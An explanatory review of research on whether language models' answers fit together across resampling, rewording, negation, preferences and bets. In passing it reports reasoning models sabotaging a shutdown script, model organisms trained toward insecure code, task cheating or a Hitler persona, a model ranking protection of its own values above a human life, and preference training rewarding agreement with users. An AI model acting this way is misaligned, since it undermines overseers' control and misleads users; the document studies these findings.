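# Consistency of an AI system's answers across related questions, and detecting contradictions from a prior over behaviours

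## What does it mean for a model's answers to fit together?

A large language model, the kind of text-generating program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, handles each conversation separately, so its answers to related questions can contradict one another. Suppose one user asks whether the flavour enhancer monosodium glutamate (MSG) is harmful, and the model replies yes, people should not eat too much of it. Another user asks whether MSG is safe, and the model replies yes, it is totally safe. *Position: It's Time to Optimize for Self-Consistency* by Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) opens with this example.

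A reviewer who read only one of the replies could pass it, since it is reasonable to advise against eating too much MSG and also reasonable to reassure someone that it is safe. But each reply says "yes" to what the user has suggested, and the reviewer has to compare the replies to see that the two suggestions are opposites.

Pres and colleagues trace the problem to training. The usual methods score each response separately and adjust the model to raise the total score, so a model can score well on every question and still contradict itself. They propose adding a function that scores the answers to a group of related questions together and gives a higher score when the answers agree. In their example, a model trained this way tells the user who thinks MSG is safe that it is, but that too much is still not good. It tells the worried user that research shows MSG to be safe.

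A context is one question or situation put to the model, together with the responses the model could give. A behaviour is one of those responses, and an answer set is a choice of one behaviour for each of several contexts. An answer set contains a contradiction if two or more of its answers cannot all be true, or if no single agent could sincerely endorse them all. The sincerity test comes from *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026), and it is useful because answers can conflict without stating any facts. For example, a model contradicts itself if it advises one user to call an ambulance and another with identical symptoms to wait until morning, because no adviser could sincerely give both pieces of advice.

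### How a model produces an answer

A language model computes how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, given the text so far. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a model continuing the phrase "So long and thanks for". The model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write a reply, the program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and computes the next set. This random drawing is called sampling, and it is why the same question can produce different answers.

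After "all", the word "the" has a probability of 0.77, so the probability of the two words together is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The probability of a reply of several hundred words is a product of several hundred such numbers, which soon becomes too small to handle easily, so researchers work with its logarithm, the log-probability. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so in base 2 the log-probability of "all the" is −1.18 for "all" plus −0.38 for "the", or about −1.56. An outcome that is certain has a log-probability of 0, and each further step of −1 halves the probability.

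A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most probable words. The program divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. If the four words above were the only candidates, a temperature of 0.5 would raise "all" from 0.44 to about 0.58, and a temperature of 2 would lower it to about 0.35. In an example from University of Washington course slides, always taking the most probable word completes "The city of Paris is" with "the capital of France", while unrestricted sampling completes it with "accordion Tuesday gravel". High temperatures move still more probability to rare words, as Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Text Generation*. Anyone who counts contradictions has to allow for this. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) warn in their survey *Consistency in Language Models* that a high temperature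 may inflate inconsistency, because it forces out words that the model would not normally produce.

Earlier text in the prompt also changes the probabilities of what comes later. If a prompt shows a few solved problems before a new one, the model tends to treat the new problem in the same way. Researchers call this in-context learning, although the model's weights, the stored numbers adjusted during training, don't change. Jurafsky and Martin point out that the model loses whatever it has picked up this way when the conversation ends. The two MSG replies could therefore diverge because the second conversation included nothing from the first. The effect of earlier text also suggests a test, which is to put the first question and its answer into the prompt, ask the second question, and measure how probable the second answer remains.

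The choice of model that supplies the probabilities also matters. Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word in billions of words of web text. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Given "Translate to French: The small dog", an early base model continued with "The small dog crossed the road." Developers then train the base model further on instructions with example responses, responses that people or other models have ranked, and problems with checkable answers. This produces a post-trained model, the kind that the public uses.

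Post-training has side effects on consistency. Training on human preferences can reward a model for agreeing with the user, which Pres and colleagues identify as a source of errors like the one about MSG. Post-training can also narrow the range of answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested whether a post-trained model could produce a prescribed mix of answers over many calls. For each of six mixes, the model gave the same answer in over 94% of 200 calls at temperature 1. A model that repeats itself even when the task is to vary its answers will look steady on many other questions too, and that steadiness is weak evidence that the answers reflect anything stable in the model.

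Free-text answers are hard to compare because two replies can agree in quite different words. Researchers often use a model judge, a language model that grades or groups another model's responses. Graham and colleagues, for example, give the judge a question with twenty responses side by side and ask it to sort them into mutually incompatible positions. Such judges are known to be affected by the order of the responses and to favour longer answers, and they may also favour text they generated themselves. The team therefore reshuffled the responses and judged them again, tried artificial sets with known groupings, repeated everything with a much smaller model, and compared the results with a statistical clustering that used no judge. The groupings held up in all four checks. Both judges were Claude models, so the clustering is probably the best protection against any bias they share.

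### How questions can be related

Before looking for contradictions, one has to decide which questions are related. The simplest case is resampling, which means asking the same question many times in independent conversations. Because the wording stays the same, it can't explain a difference between the answers. Different answers still don't necessarily contradict each other, because the question may be ambiguous or the model may have no preference between the options.

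Rewording a question changes its form but keeps its meaning. Current models seem to handle rewording well, at least for short questions. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) posed ten moral scenarios in two wordings each to five model families, including GPT-5.5. Every model gave the same verdict for both wordings on at least nine of the ten scenarios, though ten pairs allow only a rough estimate. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) test whether irrelevant text changes the answer, without rewording the question. They put a sentence about tourists at an ancient castle before an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace.

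When one question negates another, the answers fit together only if they differ. A model that answers yes to "Is the ground wet?" has to answer no to "Is the ground not wet?" The MSG questions have this form, since the users mean "safe" and "harmful" as opposites. Models find negations and similar logical changes harder than rewording. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) used 350 families of questions, each with a base question and four variants. The only answers allowed were "Yes", "No" and "Cannot be determined", so no judge was needed. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini got 98.9% of the base questions right, but it got all five questions right in only 60.3% of the families.

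The gap between the two figures counts contradictions. In 38.6% of the families, the model answered the base question correctly and at least one variant wrongly, so its answers contradicted each other. The second figure alone does not count contradictions, because it requires answers to be correct as well as consistent. The model answered both versions of a question correctly 98.7% of the time when the rewording only put it into the passive voice, but 72.4% of the time when Gu and Chen turned "if P then Q" into the equivalent "if not Q then not P". o4-mini, a model built for reasoning, did far better, answering every question correctly in 96.9% of families.

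Logical consequence links questions about different things. A model contradicts itself if it labels "This material is iron" true and "This material is metal" false, since all iron is metal. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) also describes a contradiction among three answers. Macaw, an older question-answering model, answered that a magpie is a bird and that a bird has wings, but that a magpie does not have wings. Any two of these answers are consistent with each other, so a check that compares answers only in pairs would miss the contradiction.

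Consistency is harder to judge for values, where the model has to apply one principle to a new case, because somebody must first decide whether the cases are alike. A model that condemns one lie and excuses another may have dropped its principle, or may be responding to a relevant difference between the two. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) asks a model three moral questions about each scenario, uses other models and human annotators to turn the replies into logical statements, and compares the three sets of statements in pairs.

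Finally, one can compare a model's descriptions of itself with its behaviour. A model may predict that it would refuse a request and then fulfil it, or estimate its accuracy on mathematics questions at 70% and score much lower. Pres and colleagues treat such self-descriptions as a separate class, because one response is about the others. Checking for two incompatible sentences is not enough here, because the description has to be compared with what the model did.

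### Four standards for fitting together

The most basic standard is that the answers be the same. The answer to the Buckingham Palace sum, for example, should be 22 whether or not the prompt mentions the castle first. This standard is easy to measure, but it suits only repeated or reworded questions. It would wrongly reward a model for giving the same answer to a question and its negation.

A set of statements is logically consistent if they can all be true at once. Macaw's three answers about the magpie are inconsistent. They would be consistent if the model had also denied that birds have wings, because no rule would then imply that magpies have wings, but the model would have given a second false answer.

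Many questions call for a probability instead of a yes or a no. A model's stated probabilities are probabilistically coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 that a sample is iron and 0.4 that it is metal. Every iron sample is a metal sample, so metal must be at least as likely as iron, and no single distribution could produce both numbers. A check for logical consistency alone would not detect this, because the sample could be both iron and metal.

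Another standard is joint predictability under a prior, meaning how probable the answers are together. A prior over behaviours is a probability distribution over whole sets of answers, and in practice a trained language model supplies it. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives an example prior in which people who put mayonnaise on burgers also dip their fries in it. Mayonnaise with both has a joint probability of 0.3, while mustard on the burger with ketchup for the fries has 0.175. The mayonnaise pair therefore fits together better, although mustard and ketchup don't contradict each other. Fit by this standard is a matter of degree and depends on the prior.

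None of the four requires the answers to be true. A model that told every user, in every wording, that MSG is poisonous and that nobody should eat it could satisfy all of them if the prior reflected the same belief. When factual answers contradict each other, at least one must be false, but answers that agree can all be false too. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found several questions in GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, on which every sample in every run gave the same wrong answer. Some of that agreement came from the order of the options. When the experimenters shuffled them, GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, kept the same majority answer in only 56% of the cases. Wu and colleagues still found that stable answers are right more often than unstable ones, so agreement is some evidence that an answer is correct.

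### Two words with several meanings

Researchers have no standard terms for how a model's answers fit together. Novikova and colleagues found that authors tend to define consistency to suit their own work, sometimes in conflicting ways, or leave it undefined. The meaning of "self-consistency" varies most. Wu and colleagues use it for agreement among repeated samples from one prompt, Pres and colleagues use it for agreement across different inputs, and Cheng and colleagues report a use in which it means reasoning without contradicting oneself. "Coherence" also has several meanings. Graham and colleagues note that it often describes whether a single response is intelligible, but they apply it to repeated responses to one question. Qiu and colleagues define it as the logarithm of an answer set's joint probability under a prior.

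From here on, "self-consistency voting" means sampling several answers to one question and keeping the most common one. It never compares answers to different questions. "Logical consistency" and "probabilistic coherence" keep the meanings given above. The "coherence score" is the number that Qiu and colleagues define, and a high score means only that the answers are jointly probable under the prior.

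## How often does a model contradict itself when asked the same thing again?

Current chat models rarely contradict themselves under resampling when the question is clear and the answer matters. Graham and colleagues asked 16 OpenAI and Anthropic models 175 such questions, 20 times each, and every model took a single position on at least 71% of them. Studies of other kinds of questions report more variation, but a model can vary its answers without contradicting itself.

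### Why a coherent model may vary its answers

A model may give different answers because the question is ambiguous. The sequence 1, 2, 4 can continue with 8, if each number doubles the last, or with 7, if the gaps grow by one, so giving each answer on different occasions isn't a contradiction. *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2023) tested the models of the time on such sequences and found average consistency across contexts of 67% to 82%, with more capable models scoring higher. Even the consistent models usually gave substantial probability to other valid answers, and they were poor at judging their own consistency. The consistency scores measure how reliably a model chooses one interpretation of an ambiguous question, so the models didn't necessarily contradict themselves in the other 18% to 33% of cases.

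Ambiguous instructions can also produce behaviour that looks alarming. Graham and colleagues describe an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues told reasoning models to work through a series of problems and to allow a shutdown. The models often sabotaged the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda later found that most of the resistance disappeared once the prompt made clear that the shutdown took priority.

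The other reason answers differ is indifference. A person who likes tea and coffee equally may choose differently each day, and a model with no preference must still pick something if the question requires it. When researchers in one study of preferences offered GPT-4o a neutral option, it chose that option in every comparison. A count of differing answers therefore includes both contradictions and variation that a perfectly coherent agent could show.

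### Counting incompatible positions

Graham and colleagues tried to remove both causes by choosing the questions carefully. Each question is short, has one natural reading, and either has a clear-cut answer or concerns something serious. In one, a user who has had four beers but feels fine asks whether it is all right to drive ten minutes home. Others ask about a lost wallet, the tools the model can use, its goals, or what it would do if it could copy itself out of its developers' control. The model answers in its own words. Refusing every time, or calling the question unclear every time, counts as one position.

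The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then groups the 20 responses by position, and the measure of incoherence is the entropy of the grouping:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of responses in group k, and the logarithm is natural, so entropy is measured in nats. Suppose 15 of the 20 responses tell the driver to stay put and 5 say the drive is fine. The entropy is −(0.75 ln 0.75 + 0.25 ln 0.25), or about 0.56 nats. Raising e to that power gives the "effective number of positions", here about 1.75. An even split between two positions would give 2, and a single dissenting response among 20 would give about 1.2. If all 20 responses agree, the entropy is 0 and the effective number of positions is 1.

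The 16 chat models ranged from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5.4 and from Claude Sonnet 4 to Claude Fable 5, mostly with extended reasoning switched off. The entropy of their positions averaged 0.06 nats, or 1.06 effective positions. Depending on the model, all 20 responses took the same position on 71 to 94% of the questions.

Models with narrow extra training were much less consistent. Safety researchers build such models, called model organisms, as stand-ins for an AI system with bad goals. Graham and colleagues tested six training recipes on GPT-4.1, and the extra training raised the average entropy by between 0.10 and 0.85 nats. One model, trained to answer coding requests with insecure code, scored 0.89 nats, or about 2.4 effective positions. When each was asked 20 times to describe itself, the original GPT-4.1 took one position, while the insecure-code model gave five incompatible identities.

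Earlier researchers reported that another model adopted a Hitler persona after training on harmless facts that together match Adolf Hitler's biography. But the model named Hitler as readily when the user asked "Who am I?" as when asked who it was itself, which suggests that the training made Hitler a likely answer to many questions without giving the model a stable identity. Researchers who use such models to study coherent bad intentions cannot easily tell which goal to attribute to a model that claims to seek power in one response and to protect people in the next.

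Graham and colleagues tried three ways of changing the training data. Adding written-out reasoning to the examples lowered the entropy of three models by 0.27, 0.16 and 0.33 nats, but it stayed well above that of the ordinary chat models. Rewriting politically slanted economics answers in the tone of a chat assistant made no discernible difference. Mixing the economics data with an equal amount of ordinary data restored consistency to the original model's level. The team ran only a few trials, so the cause is still uncertain. Lost ability may explain some of the inconsistency, because the insecure-code model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 94% to 78%, and that of a model trained to cheat on its tasks fell to 74%. It can't explain all of it, since the Hitler model lost no accuracy and was still incoherent.

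### How far to trust the result

The judge's repeated passes over 5,075 sets of responses, in shuffled order, agreed 92% of the time on whether a set held more than one position. The smaller judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, agreed with the main judge equally often. On 87 artificial sets, some with one dissenting response among 20, the judge made no mistakes. Clustering without a judge also split 1,325 of the 1,400 sets that the judge had split. This is limited support for the judge's verdicts, because the clustering found an average of 6.3 clusters per set, compared with the judge's 1.5 groups, and would probably have split most of those sets anyway.

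Graham and colleagues designed the test to flag only glaring contradictions, and they don't claim that a good score proves a model coherent. They chose the questions by their own judgement, without an independent test that each one is clear and important. Developers also train chat models to respond in a fixed way to questions with clear-cut answers, which may inflate those models' scores. Twenty samples can also miss a rare contradiction. A model that gives a dangerous answer 1% of the time has an 82% chance of never giving it in 20 attempts.

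Measuring entropy over groups of answers predates this study. Kuhn and colleagues introduced "semantic entropy" in 2023, and researchers adopted it to detect hallucinations, the false statements that a model makes up. *HalluScan* (2026) describes the method as grouping two responses together only if each entails the other. By that rule, "call an ambulance" and "call an ambulance and unlock the front door" belong to different groups, because the shorter advice doesn't entail the longer. Graham and colleagues' rubric would put them together because they are compatible. Semantic entropy measures how much the answers vary in meaning, and they can vary without contradicting each other.

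Later work mostly reduced the computation needed for semantic entropy, which requires sampling and comparing many responses. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) estimates it from the model's internal activations, and *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses a Bayesian estimate. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) still uses the original detector, with 25 samples per prompt, to test what it misses. Like Graham and colleagues' measure, semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model repeats every time.

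### Do larger models contradict themselves more?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, came to a gloomier conclusion with a different measure. They wanted to know whether advanced AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. To find out, they split a model's error into a systematic part (bias) and a random part (variance):

error = bias² + variance

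"Error-incoherence" is the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if all the error comes from variation between samples.

Error-incoherence is easiest to follow in the version for programming tasks, where a program earns 1 if it passes a test and 0 if it fails. Suppose a model writes the program 30 times and passes 24 times, for an average of 0.8. The error is 0.2, the squared bias is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and the variance is the remaining 0.16. Error-incoherence is 0.16 / 0.2, or 0.8. If another model passes only 6 times out of 30, the variance is still 0.16, but the error is 0.8 and error-incoherence falls to 0.2. Both models depart from their usual result equally often, yet the better one scores four times as high, because error-incoherence on a single test equals the pass rate.

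Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included GPQA, the general-knowledge test MMLU, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions in every setting. Harder questions take longer, so the team compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy. Averaging several attempts reduced the random part of the error, as theory predicts.

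The results for model size were mixed. As the Qwen3 models grew, error-incoherence fell on easy MMLU questions and rose on the hardest, though the rise was noisy. The team also trained small models to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so a larger share of the remaining error was random.

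RobertM (2026) objected in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that this is not what people mean by incoherence. A model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias counts as highly incoherent even though it almost never errs, while a broken model that gives one answer to everything counts as coherent. RobertM also argued that the evidence on scale favoured the opposite conclusion, since error-incoherence in the Gemma 3 family fell with size on four of five groups of questions.

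Graham and colleagues later traced the problem to the calculation for multiple-choice questions. It compares the samples with a kind of average that puts almost all its weight on the most common answer. If that answer is correct, the bias is close to zero and all the error counts as random. Graham and colleagues ran the released code on invented answers to a three-option question. The table below shows the results, with the entropy of the same answers in the last column.

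| Samples choosing A (correct), B and C | Error-incoherence | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 1, 0 | 1.000 | 0.35 |
| 1, 8, 0 | 0.125 | 0.35 |
| 4, 3, 2 | 0.997 | 1.06 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 0.940 | 1.10 |

The score is variance divided by total error, and higher is worse. A model that is right eight times out of nine gets the worst possible score, worse than that of a model that guesses at random. This way of scoring can by itself make scores rise with model size. A question that a small model always gets wrong adds to its total error but not to its variance, which keeps its score low. Once a larger model gets that question right, the score goes up, even if the larger model changes its answers less often.

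Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the same data, including entropy and how often two samples disagree. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four fell from the smallest to the largest model in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, while error-incoherence rose in Qwen3 and Gemma 3. The four measures also fell on GPQA.

The published replies answer RobertM's post and predate this re-measurement. One member of the original team agreed that "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. Sohl-Dickstein, another member, defended the measure, arguing that AI companies already work to reduce total error and that the open question is what the remaining failures will look like. He added that two of three settings showed a robust link between intelligence and error-incoherence, but those two only weakly support a claim about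 large language models. One is the experiment with small imitation models, none larger than about 5 million parameters, and the other is a survey in which eleven people ranked animals, humans, institutions and AI models. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship with intelligence inconsistent and describe the effect of long tasks as their most robust finding.

The objection is weaker against the finding about long reasoning. Accuracy falls on questions that take longer, which should lower error-incoherence, but error-incoherence rose. The cause is less certain, because some questions may have more answers that a long argument can support. In either case, error-incoherence describes the make-up of a model's errors. Entropy and disagreement are better measures of how often a model changes its answer, and in these data both fall as models get larger.

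### Rewording and framing

A model's answers can vary even when the wording stays the same, so a study of rewording has to measure that variation too. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, did this with 6,614 pairs of medical questions. One question in a pair might ask whether a treatment works and the other whether it does not work. Both prompts contained the same summaries of clinical trials. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model judge recorded whether each answer described the medical outcome as higher, lower, the same or uncertain.

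Two answers to the same positively framed question agreed 76.2% of the time, and answers to oppositely framed questions agreed 72.0% of the time, so most of the disagreement occurred without any change of framing. Some of this disagreement was probably not contradiction, since "the same" and "uncertain" count as different answers. Framing mattered more in conversations where the user kept pressing the point over four turns, with agreement at 78.4% for the same framing and 70.7% for opposite framings.

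Simple rewording has smaller effects than earlier work suggested, and part of the earlier effect came from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and found that rigid scoring methods often missed correct answers that were worded unexpectedly. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions of six multiple-choice tests. The most harmful paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by an average of 0.4 points, and none of the six open models lost more than 1.2. GPT-5 lost 5.7 points, though it ran with minimal reasoning. Typing and spacing errors lowered accuracy more, by about 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 9.3 for GPT-5.

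These averages can hide contradictions, because accuracy stays the same if a paraphrase corrects one answer and makes another wrong. Romanou and colleagues therefore also tracked individual questions, and found that prompt changes could account for up to half of the variance in whether a model answered correctly. They ran each version only once, so that share includes ordinary sampling noise. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested decisions instead of factual answers, asking models which of two problems to deal with first. Across 262 reworded prompts, four models showed no statistically reliable shift in their choices. As with accuracy, a stable overall rate doesn't rule out changes on individual prompts.

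Leading questions are harder for small models. *FramingQA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) gave nine open models cases from law, finance and medicine and asked about each case in dozens of ways, some of them suggesting a wrong answer. On multiple-choice questions, the models averaged 48 to 60% accuracy, but they answered every version correctly for only 1 to 35% of the cases. On yes-or-no questions, no model answered every version of any case correctly.

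The yes-or-no result exaggerates the inconsistency. One wrong answer among more than 50 is enough to fail a case, and the models had to answer without reasoning first. Some questions took the form "This is not a courts question, correct?", where a plain "no" can mean either "no, it isn't" or "no, that's incorrect". The multiple-choice questions had no negated versions, so they are better evidence that a suggestion in the question affects the answer. On these, most models did worse than on a neutral question when the wording suggested a wrong option, and all did better when it suggested the right one.

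Graham and colleagues separated the effect of framing from ordinary variation. They asked each of 20 mostly factual questions in three ways, for example neutrally, with the offer of a tip and with a threat, and sampled 20 responses to each version. The judge sorted all 60 responses to a question into a shared set of groups. The average entropy within each version measures ordinary variation, and the additional entropy in the pooled responses measures the effect of framing. If a model always answered yes when offered a tip and no when threatened, all of the entropy across those two versions would come from framing.

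All 16 chat models took a single position on at least 17 of the 20 questions, and half did so on all 20. The insecure-code model did not do so on any of them. The economics models with an assistant's tone were as stable on these questions as the ordinary chat models, but the change of tone had not helped on the 175 main questions, so its effect remains unclear. Among the models that varied noticeably, the variation within a single framing was several times larger than the variation due to framing.

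## Do a model's values, beliefs and actions agree across different questions?

Models' answers are less consistent across different questions than across repeated or reworded versions of the same question. Researchers have recorded models valuing an improved option less than the original, betting against their own probability estimates, and rejecting work they had just produced. Some of these mismatches are contradictions. In other cases, the model has only a weak preference that a small change can reverse, or the second question differs in a way that justifies a different answer.

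### Fitting one ranking to many choices

Much of the case for coherent values in language models comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The team wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer, requiring them to reply "A" or "B". They repeated each question with the options in both orders, so every pair produced a probability instead of a single answer.

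They then looked for a utility for each outcome, a number for how much the model values it. They let each utility vary randomly around an average, which gives this probability that the model chooses x over y:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is the average utility, σ is its spread, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0, and both have a spread of 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time. When the fitted utilities predict the model's choices well, a single ranking summarises its preferences.

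The predictions were more accurate for larger models, which also had fewer preference cycles. A model has a preference cycle if it prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, so no ranking can match all three choices. The largest models had cycles in less than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, they named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

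A good fit doesn't show that the preferences are strong, because the format forces a choice. Mazeika and colleagues used GPT-4o's utilities to calculate that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had GPT-4o compare the same 11 countries on two answer scales. Its answers formed a hierarchy of countries on a four-point scale without a midpoint, but on a five-point scale it always chose "No preference".

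The two sets of answers are compatible, but a completely indifferent model would produce no hierarchy beyond chance. The forced answers therefore probably reflect a slight leaning. Training may also have taught GPT-4o to call all lives equal without removing the leaning. Either way, an exchange rate of ten to one greatly overstates what the model would endorse.

### Making one option better

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue in *Incoherent Values?* that a utility function fitted to a fixed list of choices is weak evidence of coherent values. They argue that the real test is whether the preferences extend to new cases. For example, if a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B.

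They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and had Claude Opus 4.6 write six variations of each, three worse and three better, to form a ladder. One ladder, about ten minutes of human happiness, rises from a faint flicker of contentment through mild and ordinary happiness to a joy more intense than anything the person has ever felt. The team kept only ladders whose order GPT-5.5 could reproduce. When the tested models compared two steps of a ladder directly, they agreed with the order in 97.3% of cases on average.

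Each model then compared every step of the ladder with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. As the ladder option improves, the model should never become less likely to choose it. Averaged over 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the resulting seven-point curves met this standard. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning did best at 80.1%, and the base version of GLM-4.5, an open model, did worst at 10.1%.

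An example in MINT's *Incoherent Values?*, a slide presentation from the authors' laboratory, compares the levels of the happiness ladder with saving one alligator from death. The post-trained GLM-4.5 became less likely to choose the happiness over saving the alligator when the happiness increased from mild to ordinary, and again when it increased from the happiest moment of a person's life to something better still.

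Suppose the model chose mild happiness over the alligator in 12 of 20 trials, but ordinary happiness in only 8. By majority, it prefers mild happiness to the alligator and the alligator to ordinary happiness. If it also prefers ordinary to mild happiness in a direct comparison, its preferences form a cycle:

ordinary happiness > mild happiness > alligator > ordinary happiness

A fall from 18 trials to 16 would also fail the test, but it would not create a cycle, because the majority would favour happiness both times. Such a cycle requires the rate to fall from above one half to below it. Since 40.5% of curves failed the test, at most that share contain such a cycle, and the true share may be far lower. Most of the falls were small compared with the overall rise. When Ajayi and colleagues fitted the closest curve that never falls, it accounted for about 93% of the variation on average.

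The strict test also makes models hard to compare. A flat curve passes, so a model that always chooses human happiness over the alligator cannot fail. Opus 4.6 had notably flat curves. For the base model, the team calculated choices from log-probabilities instead of counting replies, so even a tiny dip could cause a failure. This may explain why the base model had the lowest pass rate even though it had one of the best fits to a rising curve.

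Reasoning before answering raised the pass rate in five of the six models that the team tested both ways:

| Model | Curves that never fall, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4 in both conditions, and Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence does not simply increase with scale. Their evidence comes mainly from one family of three models. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, however, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models that had to perform the tasks they chose, and found that more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. The two studies measure different things, since a model can choose consistently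 between kinds of work and still value an improved option less on some comparisons.

### The same choice inside a different task

Real users rarely ask a model to choose between two states of the world; the choice arises while the model is writing something for them. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues therefore placed the same choices inside four writing tasks: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video blog script. They also included a fifth version with no task. Five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared every pair of 50 outcomes 20 times per version and could reason briefly before choosing.

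The overall ranking was similar across versions, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. But 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two versions. Under the school-essay framing, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI system's own values above preventing one human death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions under the video framing and for none under the other three framings.

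The exchange rates between outcomes also varied. Across all pairs of outcomes, the median ratio of the largest rate to the smallest was 2.47. For example, if a life has four times the utility of a sum of money in the news article, ten times in the Reddit post, and something in between elsewhere, the ratio is 2.5. Some of this variation is probably random error, because the ratio is calculated from the two most extreme of five estimates and becomes unstable when an outcome's utility is close to zero.

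Random error can't explain all the effects of changing the task. In a separate experiment, the models compared 15 countries on questions such as which has better "vibes" and which has a higher life expectancy. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task significantly altered the comparisons in 37% of tests, compared with 10% for paraphrasing and 5% for changing the temperature.

A model can have good reason to answer differently when the task changes. A ghostwriter expresses different opinions in a Reddit post and a school essay without contradicting themselves, and a model may likewise be working out what the user wants to publish. Trhlik and colleagues did not separate this from a change in the model's own preferences. This explanation is reasonable for "vibes", but life expectancy doesn't depend on whether the user wants an essay or a video. Claude Sonnet 4.6's comparisons of life expectancy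 differed significantly between six of the ten pairs of tasks, so some of its answers must have been wrong.

### Beliefs that don't match the bets

In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) checked whether a model's probabilities agreed with each other and with its actions. They tested seven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

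In their first experiment, a model saw some of a patient's measurements and estimated the chance of diabetes, then saw the rest and estimated it again. The team also asked how likely the new measurements would be if the patient had diabetes and if not. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, fixes what the second estimate should be. If the first estimate is 30%, and the new measurements have a 60% chance of occurring in a diabetic patient and a 20% chance in a healthy one, the result is

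(0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.56

A model that answers 90% has given inconsistent estimates. The average squared gap between the models' second estimates and the Bayesian result ranged from 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B to about 0.25 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If the gap were the same for every patient, it would be about 24 percentage points for Llama and 50 for Gemini. For every model except GPT-4o, the second estimate predicted the diagnosis less well than the first, even though the model had more information when it made the second.

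The models often refused to state a probability of diabetes, so the team used the probability each model assigned to the one-letter reply "T", for diabetic. This is a doubtful measure of a post-trained model's belief, because the model may put nearly all the probability on one reply even when the evidence is mixed.

The betting experiment is more convincing because it also used probabilities that the models stated in words. Pal and colleagues took questions about future events from the forecasting site Metaculus, recorded each model's estimate, and then gave it the market's probability and asked it to bet. The prompt told the model to bet in line with its beliefs. If a model gives an event a 60% chance and the market implies 75%, a bet on "yes" costs 75 cents for a 60% chance of a dollar. By the model's own estimate, it loses 15 cents on average. (A Dutch book is worse, being a set of bets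 that loses money whatever happens.)

In every version of the test, each model bet on the side favoured by its own estimate at most 79% of the time. The GPT models bet against their estimates more often than not. Most of the models could bet correctly on simple cases such as a fair coin, so they were able to do the arithmetic.

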